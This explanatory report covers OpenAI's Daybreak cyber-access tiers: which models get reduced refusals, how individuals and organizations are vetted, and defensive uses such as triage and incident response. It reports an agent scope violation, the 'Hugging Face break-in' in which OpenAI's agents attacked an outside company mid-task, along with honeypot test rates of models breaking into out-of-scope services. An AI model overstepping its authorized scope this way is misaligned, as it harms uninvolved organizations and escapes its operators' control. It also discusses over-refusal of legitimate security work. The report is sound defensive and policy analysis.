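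Whether a request is refused can also depend on the model. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the standard version of GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching after tests in which the model developed exploits, including for two zero-days. A Blue customer who tries the setup check on Astra could therefore get a refusal even if GPT-6 Sol would write the exploit.

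### Which models Blue covers

The table shows the treatment of security requests on each model, according to OpenAI's overview page as of 30 November 2026.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
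| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organizations with Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for the model |

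The exception in the third row depends on whether OpenAI has approved the customer's organization for Red. For example, an analyst at a hospital approved for Red can use GPT-6 Astra with reduced refusals, even if the hospital has given the analyst only Blue. An independent analyst with Blue gets standard safeguards on Astra and can't apply for Red, since OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for that tier. OpenAI hasn't said whether the hospital analyst gets the same treatment on Astra as a colleague with Red, or something stricter.

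Most Blue customers lose the reduced refusals when they move from GPT-6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, even though their approval hasn't changed and the Daybreak switch may still be on. They therefore have to choose between the newest model, with ordinary blocks, and an older one that is more likely to complete their security work. The older model may well be better for malware analysis.

According to OpenAI, developers who use GPT-6.1 Terra through the API must ask for Daybreak in each request, or the request gets standard safeguards. With earlier models, leaving out the setting could give the customer the highest available tier by default. Chat Completions, an older API interface, always applies standard safeguards to Terra, so an approved company whose software uses that interface would see no change.

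OpenAI lists fewer models for customers who buy access through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, with only GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and only GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red.

Blue's model coverage changed during November, and the accounts of Astra's availability are hard to follow. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that a group of testers would get Astra first for advanced security work, and that access through Blue would follow. On 5 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), the company was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and to individual security researchers. About two weeks later, the overview page still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers, and OpenAI wrote there that it was "working on extending" them to Blue.

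The statements would be consistent if OpenAI gave some Blue customers early access individually while the help page described the general rule, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. By 30 November the page included the exception for organizations with Red and no longer had the sentence about extending access. The exception delivers part of what OpenAI promised in September, but it doesn't help an independent researcher, or a hospital that has only Blue.

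The mid-November setup guide could also mislead customers because it gave the older rule, under which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol kept standard safeguards for everyone using Blue.

### How the coverage compares with the models' ratings

Blue's coverage partly follows OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous the models could be in cyberattacks. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High, the lower of its two thresholds, and Blue reduces refusals on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical, the higher threshold, and most Blue customers get standard safeguards on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, notes that the model needs suitable tools and access to perform at the Critical level.

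OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and Blue never loosens the model's safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol dated 17 November 2026, includes the tests OpenAI used for its assessment against the Critical threshold.

Outside testing supports the difference between the ratings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so customers may not be able to get the same results. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup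 error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models.

With a gap that large, OpenAI would have good reason to be more careful about reducing refusals on Astra than on Sol, because a mistaken approval would give an attacker a much stronger tool. But OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in coverage in its help pages. It comes closest in its safety overview, where it states that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that it "accordingly" strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. That passage connects the rating to Astra's safeguards in general, so it is an inference that the rating also explains why Blue doesn't relax them.

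The Critical rating is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. An analyst with Blue at a Red-approved hospital can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra even though it is rated Critical. That exception doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating. OpenAI may be waiting until it has more experience with the newer model, which would fit its gradual release of the older one.

The cyber models follow a different rule, and Blue customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber even though OpenAI rated it High, like Sol. The extra training improved it on some specialized tasks, but not enough to reach Critical. OpenAI therefore seems to have based the limit on what the model was trained to do and how rarely it refuses, rather than on its rating.

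In August, The Next Web argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is and not who may use it, which explained why OpenAI could delay Astra and release GPT-5.6-Cyber within three days. That distinction has since become less clear. The framework requires adequate safeguards for dangerous models, and OpenAI counts vetting and restricted access among its protections against misuse. A higher rating can therefore lead OpenAI to offer reduced refusals to fewer people, even though the framework doesn't mention Blue or Red.

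### GPT-6 Cyber

Red's most advanced model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra and released on 5 November. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model's purpose is to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Like Astra, it has a Critical rating.

OpenAI paid particular attention to scope because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents attacked an outside company while working on a task. Riley describes a new test, ExploitGym Honeypot, that recreates this situation. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment that also contains supporting services with weak security. Breaking into one would be easy, but it counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs (about 1 in 1,400), compared with 5.51% (about 1 in 18) for GPT-5.6-Cyber.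 OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it added the instructions.

This is a large improvement on a problem that refusals don't address. The model may be right to help a user test a server they have permission to test, but the work becomes an attack if the model then breaks into the server next to it. The test covers one kind of opportunity to overstep, in an environment that OpenAI built, so the rate could be different in a real company's network.

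Accounts differ on how much more capable GPT-6 Cyber is than Astra. According to Riley, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. In an early research project on the Firefox browser, it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Irregular, an AI security company that tested both models, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges.

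If Irregular is right, many Blue customers can already use a model with roughly the same ability as GPT-6 Cyber, because Astra is available to them with standard safeguards. They mainly lack permission to use that ability for advanced security work. Astra also lacks GPT-6 Cyber's additional training to stay within scope, which would matter most for an agent that works for hours without supervision.

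OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this restriction to concerns that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Riley reported that all Red customers would get access to GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks, and that GPT-5.6-Cyber was opening to the whole Red tier in the meantime. On 30 November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval in addition to Red.

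## How individuals, organizations and partners are approved

Blue takes effect for a defender only after verification, approval and activation. Verification establishes that a person is who they claim to be, or that a company is a real business. Approval is OpenAI's decision to let that person or company use Blue. Activation reduces refusals for a particular user, project or request.

A user can have one without the others. OpenAI notes on its troubleshooting page that a person can remain identity-verified after losing access because of an account-security problem. A hospital can also hold an approval for weeks without any of its analysts benefiting if its administrator hasn't changed the settings.

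The route to approval depends on who is applying and whom they will serve.

| Applicant | Main steps | Tiers open to them | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Account security, identity check, review | Blue | Their own authorized work |
| Organization | Intake form, business check, suitability review | Blue, or Red with separate approval | Internal security work |
| US government body | Verification as a government entity | Blue, or Red on request | Internal security work |
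| Security vendor or service provider | Partner program | Blue or Red, depending on the work | Products and services for customers |

Some people don't need any of these routes. A programmer who wants to scan their own code can start with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin under standard access, as jakubfras points out in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, a guide for security professionals.

### Individual applicants

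An individual must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid ChatGPT plan. The application is a checklist in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes on its overview page:

1. Turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter sign-in setting, and register at least two secure ways to sign in. One of them must be a physical security key.
2. Save the recovery keys, which are single-use codes for getting back into the account, and sign in again.
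3. Complete the identity check.
4. Choose which physical key to use for Daybreak. This is a separate item from registering the key for sign-in.
5. Check the result. Finishing the other steps doesn't guarantee approval.

The order matters, because applicants can't start the identity check until their plan and account security meet the requirements.

Advanced Account Security makes an account harder to steal but increases the risk that its owner will lose access. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting disables passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. It also shortens sessions and keeps users' conversations out of OpenAI's training data. Someone who loses every sign-in method can enter a recovery key, but the account stays locked for another 48 hours, which could interrupt a researcher's investigation of an intrusion. A researcher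 who had also lost the recovery keys might lose the account for good, because OpenAI's support staff can't restore it.

Applicants report that Persona, an outside identity-verification company, runs the individual identity check. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one applicant described finishing Persona's form and then seeing a message in ChatGPT that either their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Data that OpenAI's servers sent to the applicant's browser listed the account and plan as eligible but the verification as failed.

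The applicant accepted that completing Persona's form didn't prove Persona had approved it, and asked OpenAI only to check that its stored result matched Persona's. By the applicant's account, support staff replied several times that they couldn't override decisions, which the applicant hadn't asked them to do. The thread gives only the applicant's side, but it shows how little a rejected applicant can find out. Persona may have rejected the documents, OpenAI may have rejected the person, or there may have been an error in transferring the result between the two companies.

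Employees can't apply as individuals with an account that an enterprise manages, or one whose email domain a company has verified and claimed with OpenAI, because Advanced Account Security isn't available for those accounts. Individual Blue users who belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace are still subject to the security rules. Another person in the same forum thread had held Trusted Access since mid-April through a work address, then found that the address was ineligible for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, but the identity check on the new account failed. An employee in this position may do better to have the employer apply.

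### The physical security key

A FIDO2 security key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. FIDO2 is an open standard for signing in without a password. When a user registers the device with a website, the device creates two linked numbers: a private key that stays inside the device and a public key that goes to the website. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random challenge. The device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The browser ties each signature to the website's address, so a fake login page can't collect a signature that works on the real site.

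A passkey on a phone or in a password manager uses the same method, but some passkeys sync between devices, so copies exist. OpenAI accepts these as a second way to sign in but not as the required physical key. The physical key must have a current FIDO2 certification and prevent its private key from being copied, synced or backed up. During registration, it must also pass attestation, in which the device sends signed information about its model for OpenAI to check. OpenAI currently rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120 by name.

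These rules make approved accounts harder to steal or sell. A criminal can email a stolen password to a buyer but would have to send a physical key by post. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* also argues that physical keys disrupt the trade in compromised accounts. Yubico has a commercial interest in the rule because it makes such keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, but the technical point is sound. The key doesn't prevent the approved person from misusing the account.

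In *Introducing Advanced Account Security*, dated 30 April 2026, OpenAI gave individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models until 1 June to turn on the setting. Software passkeys were still enough then, but on 10 August OpenAI announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September. According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, members without a key would fall back to default model access.

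Yubico (2026) said the requirement was in effect on 1 September, but OpenAI's later help pages give existing individual Blue users until 1 October 2026 to meet the requirements and keep their access. New applicants must meet them before the identity check.

Users must continue to meet the requirements after approval. OpenAI can withdraw Blue from someone who turns off Advanced Account Security, no longer has a qualifying key on the account or moves to an ineligible plan. Correcting the problem doesn't restore access automatically. A user who lost access over account security must repeat the identity check, and OpenAI reviews the new application but doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI recommends a second hardware key as a backup but doesn't require one. Someone who loses their only hardware key can still sign in with their other method, but they no longer qualify for Blue if they remove the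 lost key before registering a replacement.

### The accounts that lost Blue in August

In August 2026, some approved individuals lost access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. Several users dated the loss to 19 August in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on the company's forum. One had received Blue eight days earlier, and another had used it for a single day. Their verification page had reset as though they had never applied, and several wrote that they had received no warning.

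OpenAI replied in the thread that the problem affected "a limited set of users", without giving a number, and that it had emailed them instructions for verifying again. People reported the problem in more than a dozen posts in the thread, but an unknown number of others may have had it without posting.

OpenAI's two accounts of the fault differ slightly. In the forum reply, it wrote that access was "no longer active" because of a technical issue. On the August version of its troubleshooting page, it wrote that it had corrected an issue in the verification process and then "removed access from affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts". The second version suggests that OpenAI had approved some people without a proper check because of the fault, and that it deliberately withdrew their access after fixing the process. That would explain why it asked them to reapply under the current rules instead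 of restoring their old approvals. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and it apologized for what it called its own error.

Reapplying didn't work for everyone. Some users couldn't open the verification form from OpenAI's email. Others got through Persona's check but were then told they had failed, and two reported that the system blocked them after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month reported reapplying as instructed and being found ineligible. Support staff acknowledged the original fault but said they couldn't restore the old result or change the new one.

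Some of these people may not have met the requirements. But several previously approved users had similar failures, which could also mean there was a second technical fault, and the users couldn't find out which was the cause. At the time, OpenAI didn't allow retries or appeals. By November it had started letting applicants try again if the verification form offers another attempt. Support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

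### Organizations

A hospital that wants Blue for its security team applies as an organization. It fills in an intake form, where OpenAI may ask about the hospital's security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the OpenAI account it expects to use. Persona then emails the contact named on the form to carry out a Know Your Business check, which generally confirms that a business exists and establishes who owns or controls it.

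OpenAI then reviews the applicant's eligibility and suitability itself. Persona's check can show that the applicant is a real hospital, but OpenAI judges whether the hospital has a good use for Blue. OpenAI states that a purchase alone can't guarantee access.

According to OpenAI's setup guide for business customers, the hospital's approval confirmation should identify the approved tier, models and users, and the account and products through which those users can access the models. OpenAI then prepares the account and sends the administrator a welcome email. Approval for Blue doesn't include Zero Data Retention, which the hospital has to request separately.

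The physical-key rule for individuals doesn't apply to organization-level access. In April, OpenAI allowed organizations to attest instead that their single sign-on resists phishing. With single sign-on, employees use one company login for many services, so an employer can enforce its security rules and remove a departing employee's access in one place.

Red has stricter conditions. An organization needs separate approval even if it already has Blue, and it must enforce single sign-on in every OpenAI organization or workspace where it uses Red. Using GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval specific to that model. By default, customers who use the model through the API must also give OpenAI a list of the IP addresses they will connect from, so credentials stolen from the hospital would not work from another network.

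OpenAI doesn't accept applications for Red from individuals. In its August announcement, it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organizations, but by November it offered individuals only Blue. A few people may have Red as an exception.

By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). These figures don't separate Blue from Red. They also leave out the applicants OpenAI turned down, so they don't show how selective the review is.

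### Government bodies

US government bodies have an easier route to approval. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (10 September 2026), OpenAI promised to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity for Blue, at half the standard commercial price. A county water department would therefore have to show that it is part of a government, but apparently would not have to justify its plans for Blue. Government defenders can also request Red, at the full price.

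The offer accompanied an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal procurement. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and halves the price of using ChatGPT models, with no platform fee or minimum order. GSA doesn't mention Daybreak in its announcement, so the promise of approval for Blue seems to be OpenAI's policy and not a term of the agreement.

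On 23 September, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to give the country's government access to Daybreak for protecting civilian infrastructure. Ukrainian teams are to use it to find software vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes.

### Security firms with outside customers

Ordinary approval covers only a customer's own security work. A hospital with Blue can examine malware found on its own computers, but it can't analyze malware for a separate clinic. OpenAI also prohibits approved organizations from reselling Blue, building it into products for outsiders or passing other people's requests through it.

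This would rule out much of the security industry, which exists to protect other companies. The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is OpenAI's way of including it. Its members fall into several groups:

- Consultancies and large service companies, such as Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC.
- Specialist security firms, such as NCC Group and SpecterOps.
- Technology vendors, such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, Fortinet and Cloudflare.

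OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* describes two kinds of partnership. In a product integration, a vendor builds approved capabilities into a tool its customers already use. The tool performs a limited set of tasks and returns selected results. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. For example, a consultancy might use the model to investigate a breach of a bank's computer systems and then deliver its findings and a list of fixes.

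In both cases, the partner keeps access to the model, and OpenAI states that this access "is not transferred directly to the customer". The bank doesn't need approval for Blue because its employees never use the model directly. The consultancy can serve outsiders without breaking the rule against it because OpenAI approved it for that purpose. If partners could transfer access, one approved company could give Blue to thousands of clients that OpenAI had never checked.

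The tier depends on the work. The same consultancy might use Blue to investigate a break-in at a bank and, if it has approval for Red, use that a month later to test the bank's defenses. Depending on the job, the safeguards can include identity checks, a defined scope for testing, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

To join, a firm submits an interest form. If its proposed work seems suitable, OpenAI contacts the firm to discuss the details, then helps it build and test the product or service and its safeguards before launch. OpenAI doesn't promise that applicants will be admitted, get access to a model or launch by a particular date.

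A firm can be a member before it sells anything based on Daybreak. When OpenAI expanded the program in August, a Cisco executive said Cisco was still exploring how to integrate the models. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that partners were announcing more than 35 products and services through its Daybreak Defense Network.

The rules are less clear for freelance consultants. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, and a client's written permission seems to meet that requirement. But OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal use, and its guide for organizations excludes "externally offered security services". A freelancer with individual Blue who analyzes malware for a paying client may therefore be breaking the rule on outside customers, even with the client's permission. OpenAI directs customer-facing work to the partner program,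 but the program's description is clearly aimed at companies. A freelancer would be wise to ask OpenAI before accepting the job.

### From approval to a working request

Once OpenAI has approved the hospital, nothing changes for its analysts until someone turns Blue on. Suppose an analyst wants GPT-6 Sol to explain a malicious script in Codex. The request needs several settings to line up:

1. **Administrator setting.** The owner of the hospital's workspace, its shared ChatGPT and Codex account, leaves Blue off by default and turns it on for a particular role, such as incident response. The change takes about 10 minutes to apply.
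2. **Workspace.** The analyst, who has that role, signs in to the workspace named in the approval.
3. **Model.** The analyst picks GPT-6 Sol, one of the models on which Blue reduces refusals.
4. **User toggle.** The analyst switches on Daybreak in the model picker and sends the request.

Individuals with Blue usually don't have to wait for an administrator, but they still have to choose a supported model and turn on the toggle. People who run Codex from a command line can type `/daybreak` instead.

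The hospital might also have its own software that examines suspicious email attachments through the API. This needs a separate setup, because turning on Blue in the workspace doesn't turn it on for the API. API customers divide their work into projects, each with its own keys, the secret codes that software uses to identify itself. An owner of the hospital's API organization, not just of the project, has to enable Blue for a specific project and allow about 15 minutes for the change to apply. Nobody can enable Daybreak on the default project. The software must then use a key from the enabled project, request `gpt-6-sol` and set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`.

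Because access is separated by project, the hospital could keep a chatbot for patients in a project without Daybreak. A patient, or someone pretending to be one, then couldn't use the chatbot to get the malware help that OpenAI approved only for the security team.

| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's approval | The administrator doesn't see the Daybreak setting |
| Administrator setting | The analyst gets standard safeguards despite the hospital's approval |
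| Correct workspace or project | The approval doesn't carry over, and an API request may fail |
| Supported model | The model works with standard safeguards, even with Daybreak on |
| Codex toggle | The request gets standard safeguards |
| API setting | The result depends on the model; setting it explicitly avoids surprises |

Several of these mistakes are easy to miss because the model still answers. If the toggle is off, Sol may explain a harmless script but then be blocked on a malicious one. The analyst could conclude that Blue doesn't allow malware analysis, when Blue was never on. OpenAI likewise warns Red customers that an ordinary response from GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is active. Codex users can check in their general settings whether the workspace owner has given them access, but they must still turn on the toggle.

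### What OpenAI looks for and who is left out

OpenAI publishes the formal requirements, such as the age limit and the physical key, but says much less about how it chooses among people who meet them. It lists several factors: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It doesn't explain how it weighs them or what counts as evidence of trust. An applicant can't tell, for example, whether a record of reporting vulnerabilities would make up for not having an employer in the field. OpenAI also gives no timetable for decisions, saying only that the identity check may be quick while the wider review takes longer.

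One reason for some of this secrecy is that a detailed list of the checks would help an impostor prepare a convincing application. But an honest applicant whom OpenAI rejects by mistake doesn't know what to correct and can't ask a support agent to review the decision.

Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI can't approve people whose accounts fall outside its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. They can still use ChatGPT. Yubico reported in August that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, but didn't name them.

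The other rules exclude a 17-year-old who finds bugs in open-source software, and anyone who can't pay for a plan or get a suitable security key. In September, Yubico began offering its discounted pair of keys in 10 more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Users can also buy a qualifying key from another manufacturer.

### The $1 billion in subsidized access

Cost is a problem for organizations too, especially small ones that run essential services. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that it would commit $1 billion to helping such organizations use Daybreak, with the aim that they use it up within six months. The commitment starts in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to include partner countries in the following weeks. It gives priority to:

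- water, wastewater and electricity-grid operators
- state and local governments
- smaller banks that serve one community or region
- nonprofits, people who maintain open-source software, and others with little to spend on security

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit toward OpenAI's own products, not a cash grant. A small water utility could use the credit to have a model review the old code in its control software, but not to hire an engineer to install the repairs. The credit may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion to provide, since its face value depends on the prices OpenAI sets.

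Divided equally among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that OpenAI had already approved, the credit would come to $500,000 each. A utility with one part-time security employee could struggle to use that much in six months. In its announcement, OpenAI also promises training and technical help, including a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports the security teams of thousands of US public bodies. The pilot will teach an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders to check findings, decide which are urgent and coordinate repairs.

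OpenAI had already tried a smaller version of this after attacks on US water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI, teams used the support to review code and system settings, develop patches and test them, all without interrupting water service.

Organizations register through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form, where they describe what they protect and how the credits would help. OpenAI warns applicants not to include vulnerabilities or other sensitive details. Submitting the form doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model, so a utility could be the kind of organization OpenAI wants to help and still not get Blue.

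## The defensive work Blue is meant to enable

OpenAI lists six main uses for Blue. Vulnerability triage, secure code review and patch validation deal with flaws in software, while malware analysis, detection engineering and incident response deal with attacks. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a guide for security teams, most defensive work can begin with general-purpose models and Codex Security. Blue becomes useful when the ordinary safeguards wrongly flag that work as an attack.

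### Triage, code review and patch validation

A large hospital may have thousands of open vulnerability reports from scanners, suppliers and outside researchers. In vulnerability triage, its security team decides which reports are real, which affect the hospital and which flaws to fix first. Suppose a scanner flags a serious flaw in a software library that the patient website uses. The repair can wait if the website never runs the faulty code, but the team may have to work through the night if anyone on the internet can reach that code.

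To find out, an analyst asks the model whether an outsider could reach the faulty code and what they could do there. An attacker choosing a target would ask the same thing. If fewer of these requests were blocked, the model could trace the route through the hospital's own code instead of giving general advice to install updates. Codex Security can do this for a whole backlog of reports. It compares each report with the current code and concludes that the evidence supports action, that the flaw doesn't apply, or that someone needs to look further.

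AI can also add to the backlog. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which the company mobilized more than 250 people and used AI agents to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and the agents' early severity ratings were too broad and varied with their instructions. The company refined the rating scale, had people check samples and paused routing findings until it could remove duplicates more reliably. It used its latest cyber models in the sprint, so these results can't be credited to Blue.

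Secure code review means reading a program for mistakes an attacker could use, preferably before anyone installs it. A programmer can ask Codex to review a proposed change on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code. Codex reports the severity of each problem, the evidence, the path an attacker might take and a suggested repair. If the project is public, any findings Codex posts there are public too, so attackers could learn about a flaw before the programmer fixes it.

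A request often doesn't show whether the code belongs to the person asking. Standard access still covers ordinary code reviews, so Blue probably helps most with long searches of sensitive code, such as a login system, where a useful answer has to describe an attack in detail.

In patch validation, the defender checks that a patch fixes the vulnerability without breaking anything else. Codex Security can write a regression test, a small automated check that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The team can run the test after every later change, in case someone reintroduces the flaw. When Codex can't create a reliable test safely, it records what remains unproven.

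Validating a patch can look like an attack because it may involve running an exploit. Criminals also compare old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then target people who haven't installed it. Fewer blocks could let the model demonstrate the original flaw on an isolated machine. Without that demonstration, the defender may know only that the new code looks right.

### Malware analysis, detection engineering and incident response

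Malware analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they do, how they spread and how to remove them. The model's safeguards may pause or block a good explanation of such a program. With fewer interruptions, an analyst could spend more time checking the explanation.

SentinelLABS, the research team at security company SentinelOne, tested how well models could do this work on their own. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* republishes the SentinelLABS account. The researchers chose fast16, a Windows toolkit from 2005 built to sabotage calculations in software used to model nuclear weapons. They gave each model the program, a professional tool for taking software apart, and a workspace with no network connection. The model had to label the program's parts and explain how they worked, citing a specific place in the code for every claim. The researchers introduced new evidence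 at each of the trial's eight stages.

All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol completed the eight stages. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, although some of its runs lasted a day or two. Two versions of Anthropic's Opus got further than GPT-5.5 but didn't finish.

Sol also made a mistake that could have ruined the investigation. fast16 contains 101 rules for finding and altering parts of other programs. Sol found that some of them matched two engineering applications that weren't the intended targets, and proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility component. Sol then checked whether the matches would produce a meaningful series of changes. Only those in the real target did, so Sol withdrew the theory.

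SentinelLABS concluded that even the strongest runs contained serious errors and depended on expert review at important moments. The trial used one unusual piece of malware and only a few runs of each model, and the researchers intervened during them. It is good evidence that Sol can carry out a long investigation under supervision, but it isn't evidence that Blue is necessary, because it is unclear from the republished account whether the researchers had special access to Sol.

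A detection engineer at the hospital must write a rule that catches a malicious attachment without sounding an alarm every time a nurse opens an ordinary one. To test the rule, the engineer needs to know which parts of the attack an intruder could easily change. Ten variations of a malicious command would help, but an attacker trying to avoid the alarm would want them too. Blue could let the model explain the technique in enough detail for the engineer to write a good rule. The engineer may not need working malware, since harmless test data that leaves the same traces is often enough.

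Incident response begins when someone may already have broken in. The hospital's team has to find out what the intruder did, remove them and restore the affected systems. Its analysts might give the model login records, commands the intruder typed and a program left on a server. They may then ask which other machines the intruder could reach from a stolen account, information the intruder would also want.

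A user without approval can ask ChatGPT to build a timeline of an incident or point out missing evidence. Blue is more likely to matter once the evidence includes the intruder's own tools. Delays are especially harmful here, because the intruder may still be copying patient records while the analyst rewords a blocked request.

### A reported flaw from start to finish

Most repairs combine several of these tasks. Suppose a company makes the hospital's appointment software, and an outside researcher reports that any logged-in patient can open another patient's record by changing a number in the web address.

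An engineer gives the report and the relevant code to GPT-6 Sol and asks where the program controls who can see a record. Sol finds that the program checks whether the patient has logged in but not whether the record belongs to them.

The engineer then tests for the flaw in an isolated copy of the software with invented patient records. A Codex agent logs in as one patient and requests another's record. If the record appears, the flaw is real. Otherwise, the report may be wrong or the engineer may have set up the copy incorrectly.

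OpenAI had this second problem in its own sprint, where missing components and configuration differences made it hard to tell a false report from a failed test. After improving its test environments, it reproduced 19.5% of its findings in running software. The rest weren't necessarily false, because a test can fail for other reasons. The false-positive rate after this stage was 0.81%, so confirmation is worth the effort even when a report looks convincing.

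Next, the company ranks the flaw. It considers who could exploit it, what they would gain, how many hospitals run the faulty version and whether anyone has already exploited it. Anyone can register as a patient, and the records contain medical histories, so the repair goes to the top of the list. Sol can suggest a ranking, but the company knows more about its customers.

Sol adds the missing check, so that the program releases a record only to the patient it belongs to or to staff treating that patient. The engineer reads the change and asks Sol to look for the same mistake elsewhere, since a programmer who forgot the check once may have forgotten it again.

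Finally, the engineer repeats the original test on both versions. The old version should reveal the other patient's record, and the new one should block access. A doctor must still be able to open the record, because losing access could interfere with medical care. The company also has to confirm that hospitals are running the repaired version. During its sprint, OpenAI discovered that some approved patches hadn't reached all of its machines. It rolled back 0.53% of its fixes. That rate is low, but it may not include fixes that left a vulnerability open without anyone noticing.

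OpenAI doesn't assign an access level to each step of such a case. The table applies its lists of intended uses.

| Step | Standard access | Daybreak Blue may help if | Daybreak Red may be necessary if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Usually enough | The report includes exploit code or malware | Unlikely |
| Confirm the flaw in a copy | Enough for a simple test like this one | The safeguards block a small local demonstration | The team must develop a new, complex exploit |
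| Rank it | Enough if the code and its users settle the question | The team needs a detailed account of what an attacker could do | The ranking depends on combining several flaws into one attack |
| Fix it | Usually enough | The safeguards block discussion of the flaw | Unlikely |
| Check the fix | Enough for an ordinary regression test | The team reruns an exploit on both versions | The team looks for advanced ways around the fix or attacks a live system |

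Confirmation is the least certain entry. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that Blue doesn't support determining whether a newly discovered vulnerability can be exploited, and that OpenAI leaves this to Red. Taken literally, this means the appointment company would need Red at the second step. But OpenAI says Codex Security can reproduce reported flaws where it is safe and practical, and doesn't reserve this for Red customers. SiliconANGLE's account is more plausible for memory flaws like the one in V8, which could take expert skill to exploit, than for flaws that can be demonstrated simply by changing a number in a web address.

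### How Sol compared with the specialized model

In August, OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber on four tests of security skill. The results were mixed, even though GPT-5.6-Cyber is Sol with additional security training.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit, with V8's sandbox and other defenses still on | Sol with Blue did best within 300 turns; the gap narrowed at 600 |
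| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits that run code of the attacker's choice | GPT-5.6-Cyber did best |
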